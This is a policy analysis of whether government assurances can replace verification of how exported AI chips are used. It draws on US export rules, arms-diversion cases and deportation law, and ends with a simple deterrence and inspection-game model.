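# Diplomatic assurances as a substitute for verifying how exported AI technology is used

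## What an assurance promises and what verification checks

A diplomatic assurance is a promise by one government to another about the holding, use or onward transfer of a supplied item. States have relied on such promises for decades when trading nuclear material and weapons, and governments now also give them to obtain AI chips. Verification means gathering evidence, independent of the promiser's word, that the promiser is keeping the promise. It costs money, irritates the recipient and is sometimes impossible, so a supplier has good reasons to prefer the promise alone. Whether the promise alone is enough depends on what it covers and how such promises fail.

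### AI chips and export licences

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H200 or AMD's MI325X, is a processor that does enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up most of the work of training or running a large AI model. Developers of leading models run thousands of linked chips together in a data centre for weeks. US export rules rank chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is around 15,800.

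States control the export of advanced chips because the same chip can be used for weather forecasting or weapons research. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses these exports. In its October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, BIS justified the controls by saying that advanced chips help other states to modernise their armed forces, develop weapons of mass destruction and abuse human rights.

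An export licence permits a particular sale to a named end user, who will use the item, for a stated end use, the purpose it will serve. Much of an exporter's licence application consists of promises. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), companies may apply, case by case, to sell chips with a TPP below 21,000 to China and Macau. The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military, nuclear or missile use, describe security at the receiving site, and list certain customers who will use the chips over a network. An independent US laboratory must verify what the chips are by testing samples from every shipment before it leaves. The rule has no equivalent test for what happens to the chips afterwards, although BIS undertakes to confirm the applicant's statements by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A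 Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge the conditions hard to audit once the chips are in China.

Those are promises by companies. US rules on nuclear trade similarly require the exporter to obtain a signed statement from the end user before applying, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. In a diplomatic assurance, a government makes the promise. In January 2025, BIS added such assurances to Part 740 of its regulations, with a larger chip allocation for countries "that have provided government assurances". According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new rule and had issued no replacement by June 2026.

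The running example is a data centre of 10,000 chips in a third country, one that is neither the exporter nor the rival the controls target. The unenforced rule would have let buyers without special vetting import up to 50,000 chips per middle-tier country, or 100,000 if the country's government reached a formal agreement with Washington, as Tom's Hardware reported in *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The example data centre would use a fifth of the lower limit.

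### How binding the promise is

The phrase "diplomatic assurance" is best known from deportation law, where a state promises not to mistreat a person whom another state sends back. Courts have examined these promises in more detail than anyone has examined assurances about chips. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR (2006), observed that deportation assurances are not normally legally binding and generally have no means of enforcement.

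Promises about goods take more varied forms. A treaty clause binds the state under international law. In an exchange of notes, one government sets out terms in a letter and the other accepts them in reply; the result can be a treaty or something much weaker. A political declaration puts only the government's reputation at stake. In an end-use certificate, the recipient states who will use an export and for what, and often pledges not to pass it on to a third party (retransfer). A certificate signed by a ministry is a promise by the government, usually covering a single consignment, and its force in international law depends on the wording. A government may also pledge, in a treaty or a press statement, to enforce its own export controls, and that pledge is as binding as the instrument that contains it.

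Under draft conclusions from the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, an agreement is legally binding if the participants intended to be bound. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented in June the version that the Commission's drafting committee had adopted in May. A reader has to work out the participants' intent case by case from the agreement as a whole. A clause disclaiming legal force is normally enough to show that the agreement is not binding, unless other provisions contradict it. The document's title matters little. In a maritime dispute between Somalia and Kenya, the International Court of Justice held that a "memorandum of understanding" was a binding treaty.

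Legal force also matters less than one might expect. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights, in *Othman (Abu Qatada) v. the United Kingdom*, examined a memorandum in which Jordan promised to treat a deported Islamist preacher properly. The judges accepted that it might not bind anyone in Jordanian law. They relied on it anyway on the question of ill-treatment, because the text was specific, the King had approved it, senior officers of the intelligence service that would hold the man supported it, and Jordan had a strong interest in not being seen to break its word. (They blocked the deportation for a different reason, the fairness of his trial.)

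### Whose conduct the government promises

A government that promises to keep its army away from the 10,000 chips is making a promise about people it commands. If the army uses the chips, the government has broken its promise, and there is little room for dispute. A promise that no company in the country will resell the chips is different, because the government first has to find out what companies are doing.

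Under international law, the acts of private persons do not in themselves count as acts of the state. The state does owe due diligence, which the Institut de Droit International (2025), writing about environmental harm, describes as adopting appropriate rules and enforcing them with adequate vigilance on public and private operators. In *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, adds that the duty depends on the state knowing of the risk and having power over its source. In the International Law Commission's work on cross-border harm, the state must make its best efforts but need not guarantee the result.

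Suppose the managers of the data centre truck 500 chips across the border one night. If the host government had a decent export law and knew nothing of the move, it may have done all that due diligence requires. It may not even have had to monitor the site. UNIDIR notes that when UN experts applied due diligence to cyberspace in 2021, they imposed no duty on states to monitor all activity on their networks. An exporter that wants more than due diligence has to write it into the assurance, for instance as a duty to inspect the site every year or to make good any loss regardless of who caused it.

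### What counts as verification

UNIDIR's *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024) divides verification into three phases: monitoring, technical analysis of the results, and a judgement on whether the party is complying. At the data centre, an inspector would read serial numbers off the racks and an analyst would match them against shipping records. If 60 chips were missing, someone would have to judge whether they had been scrapped or were the first sign of diversion. UNIDIR acknowledges that this judgement is often political. Even a detailed quarterly report from the operator is not verification until someone checks it against a record the operator does not control.

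Diversion here means that an authorised export is delivered to an unauthorised user or used in an unauthorised way. The Small Arms Survey's *Deadly Deception* defines it for weapons in much the same terms. The second half of the definition matters for chips because it means they can be diverted without being moved.

A post-delivery check is an inspection or inquiry by the exporting state after the goods have arrived. The nuclear counterpart is safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for nuclear material and carries out inspections to confirm that the material stays in peaceful use. Proposals for chips also include hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into or tied to a chip that report or limit its location or use. Some rely on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity, software or activity. All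 these methods can be compared by their detection probability, the chance that the checker discovers a given breach. If 60 of the 10,000 chips are missing and the inspector looks at 100 positions at random, that chance is about 45%.

### Four claims about end use

A promise about how a country will use AI chips can cover any of four claims:

1. where the chips are;
2. who holds them;
3. who uses them remotely, that is, over a network and without possessing them;
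4. what they compute.

An assurance about where chips are located does not establish who holds them. Suppose the host government promises that the 10,000 chips will stay in the country, and an inspector finds every one in its rack. If the owners sold the operating company six months earlier to a group headquartered in China, the location claim is still true, but the claim about the holder is now false. US rules treat location and ownership separately. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that a firm needs a licence to supply a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, including China, wherever the company itself is located.

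Now suppose the company named on the licence does hold the chips and has no hidden owners. It rents out 4,000 chips' worth of computing time to a reseller abroad, which is acting for a client it does not name. The client turns out to be a military contractor on a US blacklist, and it can use the chips without their leaving the company's building. Tang and Tran cite reports that actors linked to China have reached cloud services through intermediaries in this way.

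Even if every remote user is genuine and approved, one of them, such as an engineering firm, could use its share of the machine to train a model to read satellite images for Chinese military intelligence. The chips, the holder and the customer list would all pass inspection. BIS has warned that foreign parties who train models for such purposes may be added to the Entity List, its list of restricted parties, even where no export violation has occurred, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The January 2026 rule goes a little further by barring a company that rents out the licensed chips from passing on the weights of a model trained on them (the numbers that make up the finished model) to an undisclosed user without permission. A finished model fits on a disk, so it can be transferred without moving the chips.

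Evidence is harder to collect for each successive claim. Counting the chips establishes where they are. Checking who owns them requires company records, and checking who uses them remotely requires verifying the identities of customers who may lie. Checking what the chips compute requires examining work that honest customers consider confidential, and the experts Tang and Tran consulted were warier of this than of location checks. The temptation to accept a promise instead of evidence is therefore greatest for the fourth claim, where a breach is also hardest to notice.

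### Five ways an assurance fails

The state may break its word deliberately. In 1999 Jordan approved the export of 50,000 surplus rifles to Peru, and high-ranking Peruvian officials had 10,000 of them parachuted to FARC rebels in Colombia. The Small Arms Survey recounts that Jordan cancelled the rest after Colombian officials told it about the diversion. The equivalent for the data centre would be a ministry secretly giving half the racks to a friendly army.

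A private party may breach an assurance that a government gave sincerely. In 2000, Uganda's military rejected a consignment of Slovak sub-machine guns and asked its broker to send them back. He instead sold them to another dealer, and 1,000 ended up in Liberia, which was under embargo. Ugandan officials seized the remaining 1,250 when they found out. The Small Arms Survey notes that even regular on-site inspections by the exporter would not have prevented this, since Uganda thought it was returning the guns to the factory.

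Forgery is a third route, and the government named in the papers may never have promised anything. Brokers shipping 200 tons of Yugoslav arms to Liberia prepared a file for Yugoslav officials that gave Nigeria as the destination and included two Nigerian end-use certificates. A second file, for the transport agent, described the cargo as mine drilling equipment. Forgery and corruption can overlap. A Latvian procurement chief allegedly signed false papers for weapons bound for Somalia in 1992 and took 300 rifles as his share. According to the Small Arms Survey, a few telephone calls would be enough to prevent some diversions.

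Vague wording lets a recipient depart from what the supplier intended without breaking the assurance as the recipient reads it. In the European Court of Human Rights case, the preacher's lawyers argued that a promise to bring him promptly before a "judge" might be met by bringing him before a prosecutor. They also found that the Arabic and English texts differed on whether monitors would lose access to him after three years, which the two governments had to fix with further diplomatic notes. In a chip agreement, "civilian use" might include use by a university with defence contracts, and a promise not to "transfer" the 10,000 chips might or might not cover renting them out.

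Finally, the recipient can lose control of the goods. The United States gave Afghan rebels an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 Stinger anti-aircraft missiles between 1986 and 1988, and about 600 were still missing in 1996. A recipient could also lose control of a data centre through theft, a coup or a bankruptcy sale.

A threat to cut off future supplies may restrain a government that is considering cheating, but it does nothing to stop a forger and little to stop a thief. Better drafting helps only when the problem is vague wording.

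### Replacing verification and supplementing it

An assurance replaces verification when the supplier ships on the basis of the promise and gathers no evidence of its own afterwards, and supplements verification when the supplier also checks. Britain's deportation arrangements included both kinds. Jordan agreed to visits by a local monitoring group alongside its promises. The Institute of Race Relations reports in *Abu Qatada decision causes alarm* that Algeria would offer only an exchange of notes and refused independent monitoring.

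The European Court of Human Rights held that assurances are never sufficient in themselves and that a court must ask how they would work in practice. It listed eleven factors, including how specific the promise is, whether the person who gave it can bind the state, whether local authorities will abide by it, the state's record with similar promises, and whether compliance can be objectively verified. A later review of deportation with assurances, published by the UK government, called the possibility of objective verification the key consideration.

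Human rights groups have a more basic objection. A state asks for an assurance only when it already sees a danger, so, as FIDH's *Call for Action against the Use of Diplomatic Assurances* argues, the request itself admits the risk. The Court answered that it would be paradoxical if needing to seek assurances meant that a state could never rely on them. For chips, the objection is good against using assurances to replace verification, but weak against using them to supplement it. Honest and dishonest governments will both sign a bare promise, so the signature does little to show the exporter which kind it is dealing with. A promise that also lets inspectors into the building is more awkward for a dishonest government to give.

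Verification also depends on promises. An inspector can't find a breach until somebody has stated what would count as one. The sixteen UN principles that UNIDIR reproduces also call for explicit undertakings not to interfere with agreed checks or conceal things from them.

An exporter can also verify some claims and accept assurances for others. It might count the 10,000 chips every year and audit the customer list, but accept the host government's assurance about what the chips compute. It would then have verified where the chips are while relying on trust for how they are used, the concern that led it to control them in the first place.

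## How AI chip rules rely on government promises

The United States has not settled how much another government's promises should count when it decides who may buy AI chips. In less than two years, it offered extra chips in exchange for promises, required promises from Saudi Arabia, drafted and withdrew a rule that would have demanded them worldwide, and freed much of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) from licensing partly because of such promises. Its rules for China, and later for Brazil and four countries in South-East Asia, place the duties on companies and involve no promise by the host government.

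### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, during the last week of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, which assigned a numerical value to a government's promise. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Companies in eighteen allied countries, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, could buy chips without a national cap. China and other arms-embargoed countries stayed under existing strict rules. Every other country was in a middle tier and got the same allocation. The law firm ArentFox Schiff pointed out in *The Parting Blow* that India would have had no more than the Solomon Islands.

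The allocation was 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. The law firm Perkins Coie estimates in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* that this equals roughly 50,000 high-end chips. BIS would normally approve licences up to the allocation and refuse them beyond it. A government could double its allocation by giving assurances to Washington. A White House fact sheet describes these as arrangements that align a country's export controls, clean energy efforts and technology security with those of the United States, though the clean energy efforts have no bearing on whether anyone diverts a chip.

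A middle-tier company that met US security requirements could apply to become a "National Verified End User" and buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. That was more than six times the 50,000 extra chips a whole country could get through its government's promise, but the company had to agree to security measures that BIS described as concrete and verifiable. Small buyers needed neither a government promise nor this status. Under an exception from licensing, one recipient could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), and the White House put that at about 1,700 chips.

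BIS chose the eighteen allies partly because their governments already had measures to prevent diversion, so it was relying more on those measures than on promises. Buyers there still had to sign a one-time certificate promising, among other things, not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train an export-controlled model unless BIS agreed. Even so, BIS thought some risk of diversion remained with a vetted buyer in a friendly country.

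The White House fact sheet lists no penalty for a government that signed an arrangement and then failed to keep it. BIS could presumably have lowered the country's cap back to 50,000 chips, but any extra chips already delivered would have stayed in the country. No such case arose, because BIS abandoned the rule two days before exporters had to comply with it.

### Saudi Arabia and the withdrawn draft

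The Trump administration called the diffusion rule disastrous but kept the idea of government assurances. On 5 March 2026 Alper and Nellis of Reuters reported on a draft rule that would have made them a routine condition of large chip sales. The conditions rose with the number of chips:

| Size of order or installation | Condition in the draft |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | No licence, if the exporter monitors the chips and the recipient runs software that prevents anyone from linking them to others in a cluster |
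| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the recipient's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possibly also visits by US export control officials |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in US AI data centres, or security guarantees (officials were still considering this) |

The example data centre of 10,000 chips falls in the second row. Its owner would have needed an assurance from the host government, and nothing in the Reuters account suggests that a US official would have visited. A site with 900 chips could have faced closer technical control, with monitoring and a software limit, but it would not have needed a licence. BIS could have attached further conditions to the larger site's licence, but the assurance was the main condition Reuters reported for installations of between 1,000 and 100,000 chips.

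According to the same document, the administration already required Saudi Arabia to give such assurances before buying advanced chips. Alper and Nellis did not report their wording, whether anyone checks them, or what Saudi Arabia would lose by breaking them. The public terms concern investment. In a statement on X, the Commerce Department promised to follow the model of its deals with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, in which both countries agreed to invest in the United States. Investment in an American data centre doesn't show how chips are used in a Saudi one. It does give the investor assets that the US government could freeze, which might discourage the investor from breaking a promise, but only if the government is prepared to tie the investment to the promise.

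The draft also went further than the Biden rule by applying globally, whereas Biden's officials had exempted close allies from most restrictions. Saif Khan, a former Biden national security official, told Reuters that the draft could help address diversion to China but that its licence requirements were too broad. He worried that the administration meant to use them as leverage in negotiations with allies. That suspicion is reasonable for the largest sales, for which officials were considering making investment a condition, but weaker for the official visits.

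On 13 March, eight days after the Reuters report, a US government website showed that the Commerce Department had withdrawn the draft. An administration official described the discussions as preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

### The UAE rule

Four months later BIS relaxed its controls on the United Arab Emirates. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect on 10 July 2026. BIS sorts countries into groups by the risks they pose. At the time it enforced the chip licence requirement only for destinations in certain groups and for companies whose parent companies were in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The UAE was in one of those groups because of concerns about missile technology.

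BIS took the UAE out of the group, which on its own would have freed every ordinary buyer in the country from licensing. To avoid that, it wrote in a special requirement. Chips for the UAE still need a licence unless the recipient and all the end users are on an approved list, which consists of:

- UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies, contractors or grantees;
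- G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and its cloud business Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Other companies can ask to join, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS also intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, another UAE company. The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. Since the list includes the armed forces, Washington is evidently worried that someone in the UAE will pass the chips on or let the wrong people use them, rather than that the UAE's own military will use them.

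It is harder to find out what the UAE promised. BIS wrote that it was acting "in recognition of the UAE's commitment to implementing effective export controls". It also cited the May 2025 US-UAE technology cooperation deal, but did not set out the terms. The UAE's commitment is a promise to police other people, so the government can keep it even if some chips are diverted. The commitment is also very general, so it would do poorly by the standard of the European Court of Human Rights, which gave weight to Jordan's promises partly because they were specific.

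If Core42 orders the 10,000 chips for a site in Abu Dhabi, the exporter needs no licence, but it must make sure that every end user is on the list, not just the purchaser, as the Skadden lawyers Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) explain in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*. Part 744 of the US regulations still applies to those on the list. It restricts exports to blacklisted parties and for particular end uses, such as nuclear and chemical weapons, though BIS has lifted some of its restrictions on supplying missile and drone programmes in the UAE. BIS keeps an Export Control Officer in the country, who works with the authorities there to monitor trade in sensitive goods.

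The rule does not require Core42 to report where the chips are, keep them at a particular site or let anyone count them. The paperwork BIS mentions is keeping records for five years and filing electronic export declarations. The list's address column is blank for G42 and Core42, and a note explains that addresses are there to help exporters identify a recipient. The rule also sets no schedule for visits by the Export Control Officer. BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year, which it estimates will save $950 in paperwork. Each application would have given officials a chance to ask questions and attach conditions before the chips left.

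The approval of G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In the introduction to the rule, BIS explains that the two must apply again if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then. The rule's firmest deadline therefore concerns the companies' nationality, not how they have handled their chips. Becoming American might well make them easier for US authorities to investigate and punish. But the expiry ends only their right to receive more chips without a licence, so if Core42 had received its 10,000 chips in August 2026, those chips would still be in Abu Dhabi after the approval expired.

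The rule contains no penalty for a breach by the UAE government itself. The UAE could still lose its status, because BIS wrote the rule without prior notice or public comment and could amend it in the same way. The UAE would have to guess what kind of breach would lead BIS to do that.

*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that it is unclear what the United States got in return for significantly relaxing its controls. BIS defends the change first by pointing to the UAE's value as an ally. It cites the country's help against Iran and its proxies, its status as a Major Defense Partner since 2024, its trade with the United States, which is the largest of any Middle Eastern country, and its investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States. BIS also praises the UAE's system for controlling trade in sensitive goods and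 argues that working closely with its authorities helps stop smugglers from exploiting a major shipping hub.

Most of this was true before July 2026, so it does little to answer the critics. It explains why the United States would want to do the UAE a favour, but doesn't identify any new obligation by the UAE about chips. The list of recipients is a better defence. Eight of its ten named companies are American, and the US government can investigate and fine Microsoft without asking the UAE. The rule therefore depends only a little on the UAE's promises for those eight, but much more for G42, Core42 and the government agencies.

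### Pax Silica

The UAE also signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, along with the United States and eight other partners, including Israel and Qatar. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative begun in December 2025 to strengthen supply chains for semiconductors, critical minerals and energy. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026), drawing on a State Department press release, reports that the declaration establishes a "common understanding" of the sensitive technologies and infrastructure behind AI supply chains and of the need to safeguard them. The declaration also proposes five working groups, on policy frameworks, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, security hubs and resilience.

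On that description, the signatories have agreed that certain things are worth protecting and have proposed working groups. They have not promised anything about where chips stay, who holds them, who uses them remotely or what they compute. Countries do not receive chips for signing, and Al-Monitor mentions neither inspections nor penalties. The International Law Commission's test is whether the participants intended to be bound, and a shared understanding with proposed working groups gives little sign of that intent. If a signatory then let a blacklisted company rent 5,000 chips, the other nine could complain but would struggle to identify a term it had broken.

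The working groups could still produce something firmer than the declaration. A group on policy frameworks or security hubs would be well suited to drafting common rules for data centres. Until they do, an exporter shouldn't treat a signature on the declaration as an assurance about end use.

### China: certificates from companies

When BIS opened the way to sales of the H200 and similar chips to China in January 2026, it required certifications from the exporter and asked nothing of the Chinese government. Much of what the exporter certifies comes from the buyer, such as a Chinese data centre's account of its procedures for screening customers and its list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The one advantage over a diplomatic assurance is that an exporter that lies to BIS commits an offence under US law and may have a lot of business in the United States to lose.

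Before shipment, an independent laboratory tests the chips to establish what kind are leaving the country. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters who were using it lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

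The total computing power of any chip model sold to China and Macau is also limited to half of what US customers have received of that model. If American customers had received 600,000 H200s, exporters could send up to 300,000 to China, six times what the diffusion rule would have allotted to an ordinary middle-tier country without assurances. Exporters must supply evidence that they are within this limit. They must also show that the sales will not delay American orders, a condition that protects US customers but does not address misuse.

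BIS therefore gets its best evidence on the type and number of chips, and relies mostly on certificates for what happens after they arrive. Companies may still find the conditions burdensome. Alper and Nellis reported in March that national security requirements were delaying the shipments and might lead China not to go ahead.

The more lenient policy covers only buyers in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same H200s for a subsidiary in Malaysia, BIS still starts from a presumption of refusal. Until November, however, the subsidiary could rent the chips.

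### The November 2026 rule

BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centres abroad could therefore rent out chips to customers who could not have bought them. BIS narrowed this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November, after several suspected cases of diversion through Asia. Unusually, the text came from outside BIS, which attributed it to the Treasury and the National Security Council in the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

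Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, provided that the government receives monthly reports, as Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. BIS did not offer the five governments a way to earn an exemption by giving an assurance. The diffusion rule would have offered something similar, and the UAE arguably earned an exemption this way in July.

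The other main change applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold in H200s is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The diffusion rule's figures give the same TPP per chip, since 790,000,000 divided by 50,000 is 15,800. AMD's MI325X is more powerful, but its TPP is below 21,000, so it would take at least 572 of them to exceed the threshold. It would take about 380 of a future chip with twice the H200's performance.

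If the example data centre holds 10,000 H200s, the threshold is about 7.6% of its capacity. The operator who rented 4,000 chips' worth of time to a reseller with an unnamed client would be more than five times over the threshold if the client turned out to be Chinese, but the operator would have to find that out first. BIS requires data centres and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect ownership, but the licence requirement depends on what the parties know. Under US export rules, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an operator can't protect itself by not asking, though a well-prepared front company can still deceive it.

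Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network as a unified whole, so an operator cannot stay below it by spreading one customer's chips over four connected buildings. A Chinese company that rented 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators could apparently use 7,000 chips in all while staying below the threshold at every site. Those chips would be much less useful for training one large model than 7,000 in one place, but they could still run finished models well. BIS also excluded recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, because it considers them less of a threat. A customer might therefore try to hide a training run by labelling it as a recommender system.

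The control also applies when a data centre changes its customers after the chips have arrived. Operators who were already over the threshold and want to continue have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they face future export restrictions.

The new control also applies to the UAE, because BIS put it in Part 744, which approval under the July rule does not override. G42 can still receive chips without a licence as long as its approval lasts, but it needs a licence to rent more than about 760 H200s' worth of capacity to Chinese companies. For that use, the United States now has its own rule and no longer has to rely on whatever the UAE promised in May 2025, though officials still need another way to find out who is logged in to a server in Abu Dhabi.

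BIS also listed possible consequences for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. The United States might restrict imports from them, impose new licence requirements on chips, or downgrade their status in its export control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved could go on the Entity List or face temporary export bans. These are the most explicit consequences for a country in any of the rules and drafts since January 2025, and they could apply even if the country had promised nothing.

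Tolerating evasion also differs from breaking an assurance. Singapore might inspect its data centres diligently and still miss a front company, while a less careful government might never learn that it had one. To punish only the careless government, Washington would need to know what each government knew and what it did about it. An assurance with specific duties, such as an annual inspection of every site above 760 chips, would make that judgement easier, because officials could at least find out whether the inspections took place.

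## When a promise changes behaviour, and how to measure its failure

In November 2026 BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion of its chip rules with import restrictions and tighter licensing. Such a threat only works on a government that thinks Washington might find out. A small model shows how much the penalty and the chance of discovery each matter.

### A model of the recipient's choice

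Suppose the host government has promised to keep its army away from the 10,000 chips and would gain an amount G by breaking the promise. The supplier discovers a breach with probability d, the detection probability. If that happens, the government loses the gain and pays a penalty S, which stands for everything it would suffer, from lost chip supplies to embarrassment. Otherwise it keeps G. On average, diversion is worth

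(1 − d) × G − d × S.

A government that cares only about this sum keeps its promise when the sum is below zero, which is when

d > G / (G + S).

Set G at 1, so that S is a multiple of the gain. With S = 4, d must exceed 1/5, or 0.2. With S = 9, it must exceed 0.1. With d = 0, the penalty drops out of the sum and diversion is worth G, whatever the supplier threatens. The same formula gives the penalty needed at each chance of discovery:

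| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 1 |
| 20% | more than 4 |
| 10% | more than 9 |
| 5% | more than 19 |
| 1% | more than 99 |
| 0 | no penalty is large enough |

An assurance mainly raises S. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. Without the treaty, a Soviet missile defence system would have led to some American counter-move. Building the same system in breach of the treaty would have brought a hostile reaction in all areas and endangered cooperation for years. That reaction would still have depended on the breach being discovered. Similarly, the European Court of Human Rights described Jordan's incentive as avoiding "being seen" to break its word.

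Verification raises d, the chance of discovery. An assurance can also raise d if it gives inspectors access, but a bare promise leaves it roughly unchanged. Suppose intelligence agencies and journalists already give the supplier a 15% chance of discovering a diversion. With S = 4, the government diverts, because deterring it would take a chance above 20%. If a signed promise raises S to 9, that threshold falls to 10% and the government complies. If the chance of discovery is only 5%, the government diverts even after signing. A promise can therefore work without new inspections, but only where the supplier already has a fair chance of discovering a diversion.

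That chance depends on the promised restriction that is easiest to evade. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a cheat will choose the route with the least risk, so a regime's overall detection probability is about that of its weakest part. An inspector who looks at 100 of the 10,000 positions has a 45% chance of noticing that 60 chips are missing, so a penalty of 1.3 times the gain is enough to deter their removal. If the same inspector has only a 2% chance of noticing forbidden work on chips that never moved, a government that wants the computing will do the work on the chips where they are, and deterring it would take a penalty of more than 49 times the gain.

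### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on it. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may want to break a rule, and each tries to anticipate the other. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for compliance given above.

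Avenhaus's simplest case is fare dodging on Munich's public transport. A passenger has no reason to dodge once the chance of inspection reaches the fare divided by the fine, so with a fare of 3 and a fine of 60, checking one passenger in twenty is enough. In the model, fines exactly cover the cost of inspection, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. One explanation he offers is that habitual dodgers recognise the inspectors and get away in time. An export control officer who needs a visa and three weeks' notice to visit a data centre has the same difficulty. So the d in the formula has to be the chance of catching someone who is trying to avoid being caught.

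Inspectors can also raise false alarms, which harm both sides. If the inspector were sure that the recipient was honest, it would prefer not to inspect, and if the recipient were sure that it would not be inspected, it would cheat. Avenhaus finds that full compliance is therefore not a stable outcome, but becomes one if the inspector credibly commits in advance to inspecting and to how strict its test will be. This is a reason to write inspections into an assurance rather than leave them to officials' discretion, though the dates can stay secret.

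Arms control officials have often objected to models that assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would get by cheating.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies this reasoning to a hypothetical agreement between two rival powers to pause the development of frontier AI. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 if the other discovers the advance in time and resumes the race. So G is 0.7, S is 1.5, and the detection probability needed is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Gan points out that a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time. The payoffs are invented, but the same problem applies to chips. A detection probability just high enough to deter a calculating government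 gives poor protection against one that miscalculates. A supplier that could not tolerate even one large diversion needs a much higher probability of detection.

Gan also requires the threat to be credible, which means the country that discovers the breach must be better off responding than doing nothing. An exporter whose companies earn billions from the recipient may be better off doing nothing. Proposals for verifying AI agreements often give little attention to this problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, analyses detection but leaves open what response would deter a violation.

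The simple model also assumes that the recipient loses its gain on discovery. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to use mobile networks to authorise chips, notes that investigators reconstructed known diversions from shipping and payment records months or years later. By then the recipient may have trained its AI model. If it keeps the whole gain, the condition becomes d > G/S. With S = 4, the chance of discovery must exceed 25% instead of 20%, and with S = 1, even certain discovery does not meet the condition.

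### Where the model fits badly

Many governments do not want to divert anything. Their G is zero or negative, so they would comply even if d were zero, and inspections would cost money and damage goodwill without changing their behaviour. But the supplier cannot observe G, and a government planning a diversion will describe itself in the same terms as an honest one.

S can also change after the promise is made. Much of it is reputational, and reputation matters to a government in proportion to the business it expects to do later. A government that expects to lose its chip supply anyway, or that is fighting a war, has less to lose by cheating than it did when it signed.

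The fit is worst when a government promises on behalf of companies, because a reseller gets the gain while the state bears the penalty. Suppose the reseller would gain 1, Washington would impose a penalty of 9 on the host country, and the host country would fine the reseller 0.5 under its own law. The penalty of 9 gives the government a reason to police its resellers, but the reseller compares its gain with the fine of 0.5 and complies only if the chance of discovery exceeds 67%. Even capable governments struggle to police companies. Chayes and Chayes point out that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany.

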